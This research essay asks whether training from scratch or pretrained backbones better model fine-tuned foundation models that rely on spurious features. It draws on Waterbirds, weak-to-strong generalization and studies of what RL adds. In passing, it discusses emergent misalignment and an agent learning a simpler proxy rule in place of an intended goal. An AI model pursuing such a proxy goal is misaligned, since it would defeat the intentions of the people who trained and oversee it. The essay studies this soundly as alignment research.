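A pretrained backbone usually represents a fine-tuned foundation model better than a network trained from scratch does, because a foundation model also starts fine-tuning with many learned features. But Waterbirds with ImageNet weights is an extreme case, since the network can recognize the core feature before any training on the task. BERT on MultiNLI is probably closer to a foundation model learning a complicated goal, because pretraining gave it useful components but not the core feature itself. Training from scratch is still useful for studying whether a network forms a feature at all, which may matter in long reinforcement learning (RL) runs.

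### What makes a good stand-in

A stand-in for a fine-tuned foundation model is useful to the extent that it fails for the same reasons. When the failure is reliance on spurious features, those reasons depend mostly on where the network learns the core feature, how many training examples distinguish it from the spurious feature, and how much the network trains after pretraining.

| Property | Fine-tuned foundation model | Trained from scratch | Pretrained backbone |
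|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the intended feature | Mostly pretraining, though perhaps only its parts | Target data alone | Pretraining on Waterbirds, pretraining and target data on MultiNLI |
| Examples that separate intended from unintended behaviour | Often unknown, none in the insecure-code data | The researcher decides | The researcher decides |
| Training after pretraining | From a few hundred steps to long RL | All training is on the target data | Usually short |

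Pretrained backbones are clearly closer to a fine-tuned foundation model in where the feature comes from. Researchers can use the same data in both settings, so the supply of separating examples doesn't favour either one, but it does make some datasets more representative than others. The insecure-code data has no separating examples, so Waterbirds without mismatched images is a closer match for emergent misalignment than standard Waterbirds.

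Pretrained backbones are also closer to fine-tuned foundation models in the amount of training. A hundred passes through Waterbirds amount to less than 40% of a single pass through ImageNet. Fine-tuning a language model on 6,000 pieces of code is even shorter relative to its pretraining. Neither setting represents long RL well. Training from scratch would resemble long RL only if the RL continued so long that little of the pretrained model remained.

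### The argument for pretrained backbones

The argument for pretrained backbones is that foundation models already represent the intended behaviour, and fine-tuning mainly selects among existing features. If so, when a fine-tuned model does the wrong thing, fine-tuning must have selected the wrong feature, as it does when a pretrained network relies on the background in Waterbirds.

Whether a model already represents the intended behaviour depends on the behaviour. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) provides a case between Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned strong language models on labels from weaker ones, as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. To see what a strong model represented before fine-tuning, they fitted a linear classifier to its final activations using correct labels. The classifier averaged 72% accuracy on a set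 of language tasks with two possible answers, compared with 82% for the whole model fine-tuned on correct labels.

If chance is 50%, the starting model already had roughly 70% of the final margin over chance. Measured by worst-group instead of average accuracy, the equivalent share is 89% for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and about 10% for BERT-Base on MultiNLI. Web text probably contains many similar tasks and many descriptions of good and bad conduct. Nadaf found that a harmful persona was also present before fine-tuning. It is much less clear that a model has a feature for a goal people seldom write about.

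There is good evidence that fine-tuning relies heavily on existing features. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, fine-tuned CLIP on some kinds of images, such as sketches and product photos, and tested it on a kind that was not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well CLIP matched each test image with its correct label, using the cosine similarity between its vectors for the image and for a phrase naming the class. After fine-tuning, accuracy was almost zero on the worst-matched images and close to perfect on the best-matched ones. They then divided the test images into two sets and compared average accuracy, in percent:

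| Network | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| After CLIPood, which keeps the network close to CLIP | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| After fine-tuning that included the test kind | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pretrained features instead of learning new ones. Ordinary fine-tuning improved accuracy on neither set, which supports this. CLIPood is weaker evidence, because it gained 9.0 points on the poorly matched images and 5.7 on the others. The poorly matched images are also harder in general, since even networks trained on the same kind of images as the test set did 15 points worse on them.

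Fine-tuning can change the pretrained features as well as select among them. CLIP initially classified 4.5% of the poorly matched wildlife-camera photographs correctly. Fine-tuning that included these cameras raised this to 83.2%, although a new last layer alone might account for some of the gain. Burns and colleagues isolated the effect on the features and found that fine-tuning on flawed labels still made the correct answers easier to read from the network. They fine-tuned a strong model on a weaker model's partly wrong labels, then fitted a linear classifier to the new features with correct labels. The classifier's accuracy was 78%, up from 72% on the original features, which closed 60% of the gap to full fine-tuning.

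Describing fine-tuning as selection among pretrained features is therefore a reasonable approximation when the task resembles the pretraining data, and a poor one otherwise. Group DRO and similar methods also select among a pretrained network's features. Izmailov and colleagues found that, after last-layer retraining, none of these methods that they tried beat ordinary training by more than 1 or 2 points on any dataset.

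Fine-tuning can also damage a feature, so not every failure is a failure of selection. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy on well-matched images by almost 8 points. Some of that drop may come from poor weighting in the last layer, but there is also a theoretical reason to expect forgetting. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that standard fine-tuning on one task destroys what the network learned about other tasks with similar feature directions. If this carries over to language models, an intended goal that closely resembles the trained proxy might be especially vulnerable. Refitting the last layer with balanced data would help distinguish a damaged feature from an unused one.

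### The argument for training from scratch

The opposing argument concerns goals that the pretrained model doesn't already represent. If a company wants an agent to follow approval rules that it has never published, the agent can't have inherited a feature for those rules. If a simpler proxy leads to the same actions throughout training, the agent may learn only the proxy, like the networks trained on cars and trucks with a perfectly correlated digit. Reweighting the agent's existing features would not recover the intended goal.

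A pretrained model learning an unfamiliar rule is more like BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI than the CoinRun agent, which was trained from scratch. The CoinRun agent had to learn what a wall was as well as what to aim for. A language model already has features for concepts such as managers, budgets and permission, so it only has to combine them to learn a rule about them. It could still rely on a spurious feature, but training from scratch exaggerates how hard the intended rule is to learn.

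The argument would be stronger if long RL built new features on a large scale, but whether it does is still debated (*What RL Brings to Reasoning*, October 2026).

### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Most of the evidence comes from RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

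pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that is right 5% of the time has a pass@64 of 96%. If RL improves pass@1 but the original model does just as well at large k, RL has probably made the model more reliable without enabling it to solve new problems.

According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained with RL did better with few attempts, but that their base models (the models before RL) caught up with or overtook them when given many. A later study, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), looked at 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. With 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. It was right in 23.5% of single attempts, so the problems were not far beyond its ability before RL. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* also cites work in which starting the answer with a short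 cue, such as "Alright", recovered much of the gain from RL.

*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) offers a theoretical argument for the same view. It treats RL from human feedback as a reweighting of the original model's answers, so training can't introduce an answer that starts with zero probability. But language models normally give every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so in practice the limit depends on whether RL ever samples a good answer and can reinforce it. A simple reweighting also leaves out that updating a network's weights on one problem changes its answers to others.

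The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from Manufactoria-HAS, a family of puzzles. *RL Grokking Recipe* reports that a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of them in 128 attempts each, and that RL in several stages raised its success rate to 100%. If it attempted all 100 test puzzles 128 times each, its original success rate was probably below about 0.02% per attempt. Going from there to 100% is a far larger change than making a 23.5% success rate more reliable, though it doesn't prove that the ability was absent before RL.

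*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features inside the model that had no measurable role in reasoning at the first few RL checkpoints but a significant one by the end. Other features already existed in the base model, and RL amplified them. The paper interprets the 13 as behaviours that RL built from scratch. They could instead have been dormant, since a feature may stay inactive until the model starts to produce the kind of reasoning it responds to.

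The amount of training probably explains some of the disagreement. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, short RL mainly taught the model the required answer format. Another 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even under lenient marking. The paper concludes that short RL mostly brings out existing ability, while sustained RL can modestly improve reasoning.

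The two sides also differ over what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates composite abilities by improving the simpler skills they require. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will solve the whole problem in 0.6% of attempts. If RL raises the rate per step to 95%, the model will solve it in 60% of attempts. One can reasonably describe this as a new ability or as ten old ones that have become more reliable. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes that RL creates a capability only when search, interaction or new information lets the model reach behaviour it couldn't reach before.

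Counting papers doesn't settle the question. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, found that about two thirds of the maths and coding studies it cites mainly emphasize first-attempt accuracy, while about one third of them report gains when the model gets more attempts (larger k). This split partly reflects what researchers chose to measure. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that contaminated benchmarks make it hard to tell new skills from old ones.

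Overall, RL seems to do both, and the new abilities it adds seem to build on existing skills. This makes a pretrained network that lacks a ready core feature a better stand-in for long RL than a network with random weights. The evidence is indirect, however, because these studies test whether a model learns to solve a puzzle, not which of two goals it adopts when both earn the same reward.

### When the pretraining data contain the answers

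A common objection to pretrained backbones is that the pretraining data may already contain information the test is supposed to withhold from the model. Researchers call this pretraining leakage, and the birds in ImageNet are an example. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the general point that using a pretrained model brings its whole pretraining dataset into the experiment.

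In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for leakage by adapting an ImageNet ResNet-50 to a new kind of image in two ways, training only the last layer or training the whole network. When the test images were photographs, which resemble ImageNet, accuracy was about equal (97.7% for the last layer and 97.4% for the whole network). On sketches, training only the last layer gave 45.9%, against 77.1% for the whole network. On a dataset of household and office objects, training only the last layer did slightly better on average, 67.9% against 65.5%. They take this as a sign that the accuracy comes from ImageNet and not from the training images.

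The advantage of training only the last layer disappeared with self-supervised pretraining, which doesn't use labels. With one such method, MoCo-v2, training the last layer alone reached 43.4% on the objects, while training the whole network reached 57.3%. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating methods with self-supervised weights or from scratch. But their test can't cleanly distinguish leaked information from features that are easy for a linear classifier to use. With SimCLR, training the last layer alone reached only 11.8%, probably because the classifier couldn't make good use of the features, not because the pretraining images were uninformative. Yu and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that full fine-tuning can distort good pretrained features, which is another reason it might do worse.

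Leakage is a serious problem when measuring how well a network learns features from the target data. It is less of a problem when the network stands in for a foundation model, because foundation models have also been pretrained on much of what they later need. A network that could already recognize birds before fine-tuning and still relies on the background is a fair example of a model that fails to use features it already has.

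This reply assumes that the goals we care about appear in the pretraining data, and Burns and colleagues worry that they may not. Their tasks include simple science questions, and GPT-4's pretraining data very likely contain similar ones. A future superhuman model might instead have learned things through self-supervised learning or RL that no person ever wrote down. They suspect that such latent knowledge is harder to bring out and that their results are therefore too optimistic.

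As a partial answer, they repeated the experiment with image networks. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, and the students were linear classifiers on the features of DINO networks, which had never trained on class labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the student with its supervisor and with a ceiling, the same student trained on correct labels:

PGR = (student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor).

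| Student | Supervisor | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students clearly outperformed their supervisor, so a model can do this without having seen the labels in pretraining. But DINO networks are normally pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and the test used ImageNet classes, so the experiment removes label leakage but not image leakage. On Waterbirds, too, most of the benefit of pretraining remained when the pretraining used no labels.

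Having similar images in the pretraining data does not guarantee success either. For each test image, Teterwak and colleagues found the most similar of 400 million pretraining images. This similarity was a much weaker predictor of accuracy after fine-tuning than how well CLIP initially matched the image to its label. The paper also cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that contamination of the pretraining data substantially affects such results. Leakage clearly matters, but it seems to matter less than what the network learned from the leaked data.

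### Conclusions that change with the setting

Several conclusions about spurious features reverse or weaken when the starting weights change. In the table, "foundation models" means fine-tuned language, vision-language and robot models.

| Question | From scratch | Pretrained backbone | Foundation models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the core feature missing or merely unused? | Mostly missing on Waterbirds (Izmailov and colleagues), present on Dominoes below 100% correlation (Kirichenko and colleagues) | Mostly unused on Waterbirds (Izmailov and colleagues) | Sometimes unused, since warnings helped vision-language models (Yang and colleagues). Untested for a planted proxy goal |
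| Can retraining the last layer repair the network? | Hardly on Waterbirds, largely on ColorMNIST at 95% correlation (Kirichenko and colleagues) | Yes on Waterbirds, partly on MultiNLI (Izmailov and colleagues) | Untested for emergent misalignment and proxy goals |
| Does training on the target data improve the features? | It can improve the preferred feature and weaken the other (Hermann and Lampinen) | Little on Waterbirds, much more on MultiNLI (Izmailov and colleagues) | Yes on some language tasks, even with flawed labels (Burns and colleagues) |
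| Does pretraining protect against spurious features? | Serves as the baseline | Yes by worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (Kulkarni and colleagues), hardly by effective robustness on tinted ImageNet (Cohen-Wang and colleagues) | Mixed for robots (Gerigk and colleagues). Untested against a fully random start with a planted shortcut |
| Do methods keep their ranking? | JTT far ahead of ordinary training when group labels guide the choice of network (Kulkarni and colleagues) | JTT and ordinary training about equal (Kulkarni and colleagues) | Untested across starting weights |

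Conclusions about Waterbirds depend on the starting weights much more than conclusions about constructed images do. Researchers who trained only from scratch on Waterbirds might have concluded that spurious correlations prevent networks from learning the core feature, while those who used only pretrained networks might have concluded that learning the core feature is never the problem. MultiNLI and the satellite images are useful because the results on them fit neither conclusion.

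Yu and colleagues compared ten training methods for generalizing to new kinds of images, both from scratch and with pretrained weights. The rank correlation between the from-scratch results and those with supervised ImageNet weights was only 0.261, compared with 0.576 and 0.600 for two kinds of self-supervised weights. When they switched a ResNet-50 from supervised to self-supervised weights, the method RSC rose from seventh to second and Fishr fell from third to eighth.

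These correlations are uncertain. With ten methods, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, and the differences between methods were often tiny. On a self-supervised vision transformer, eight of the ten had average accuracies within 0.8 points of each other. Only two of the datasets were large enough for training from scratch. SWAD, which averages the network's weights over part of the training run, came first in every comparison, so some improvements seem to carry over between settings. These tests involved unfamiliar kinds of images rather than a planted spurious feature, but like the JTT result, they suggest that a ranking from one setting is weak evidence about the other.

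### Pretraining on controlled data

Replacing random weights with ImageNet weights gives a network features for edges, textures, birds and landscapes all at once, so researchers can't tell which of them changed its reliance on spurious features. A third design would pretrain otherwise identical networks on data with or without the core feature, then fine-tune them all on the same skewed dataset.

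The closest existing examples seem to vary how much a network pretrains, or how good its features are, more than whether one particular feature is present. Warstadt and colleagues, for instance, varied the amount of text. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of checkpoints from the pretraining of two language model families, Pythia and OLMo, in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Early checkpoints failed to outperform a weak supervisor, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly later on. This ability also correlated with how far a model represented concepts as linear directions. But a later checkpoint differs from an earlier one in everything the model learned in between, not just the feature of interest.

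Their theory does control the feature directly. The inputs x are random vectors that vary more along one direction v than along any other, and the correct answer depends on a direction v*:

x ~ N(0, I + λvvᵀ), y = f(v* · x).

Pretraining finds the direction v. Its overlap with the core feature v*, ρ = |v · v*|, measures how relevant the pretraining data are to the task, from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (v is the core feature). A random starting direction in d dimensions has an overlap of only about 1/√d with v*, or 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions. Yao and colleagues prove that a network starting from a random direction learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to d. A network that starts close enough to v* can learn from a weak supervisor and surpass it. The proof guarantees this only within about 0.6° to 6.1° of v*, depending on the function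 f, but in simulations it worked up to about 50° away.

The failure from a random start depends on f, which was chosen to represent tasks that are too hard to learn from scratch and has no linear or quadratic trend for the network to follow. The theory also has no spurious feature. Adding a second direction that agrees with v* in most of the training data would turn it into a small version of the third design, with separate overlaps for the core and spurious features.

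In one synthetic experiment, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) creates "pretrained" networks by adding random noise to the parameters of the true feature extractor, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the strong network and 9 for the weak one. The features stay frozen during training on new tasks. This controls feature quality precisely, but with frozen features the experiment can't test whether fine-tuning would build a missing feature.

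For Waterbirds, the third design could work as follows:

1. Remove every photograph that contains a bird from ImageNet, and replace these with other photographs so that the dataset stays the same size.
2. Pretrain one ResNet-50 on this version and another on a version of the same size that includes birds. Repeat both without labels.
3. Fine-tune all the networks on Waterbirds, with 0%, 5% and 50% mismatched images.
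4. Measure worst-group accuracy before and after last-layer retraining, and repeat the last-layer test on the starting weights.

If the network pretrained without birds scored well below 88% after last-layer retraining but close to 93% after fine-tuning, general visual features would be enough to learn about birds quickly, and the network would resemble BERT on MultiNLI. If it stayed near the 56% of a network trained from scratch, most of the benefit of pretraining would come from the bird images. The versions with 0% and 50% mismatched images would show whether a missing feature makes the network more dependent on counterexamples.

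The same experiment is harder with a language model. Researchers could remove all text that describes a rule, pretrain on the rest, and then use RL on tasks in which the rule and a simpler proxy earn the same reward. But a model might reconstruct the rule from indirect references or related concepts, so they would have to check that the pretrained model had not learned it. They would also have to pretrain a new model for each version of the data, which limits the design to fairly small models.
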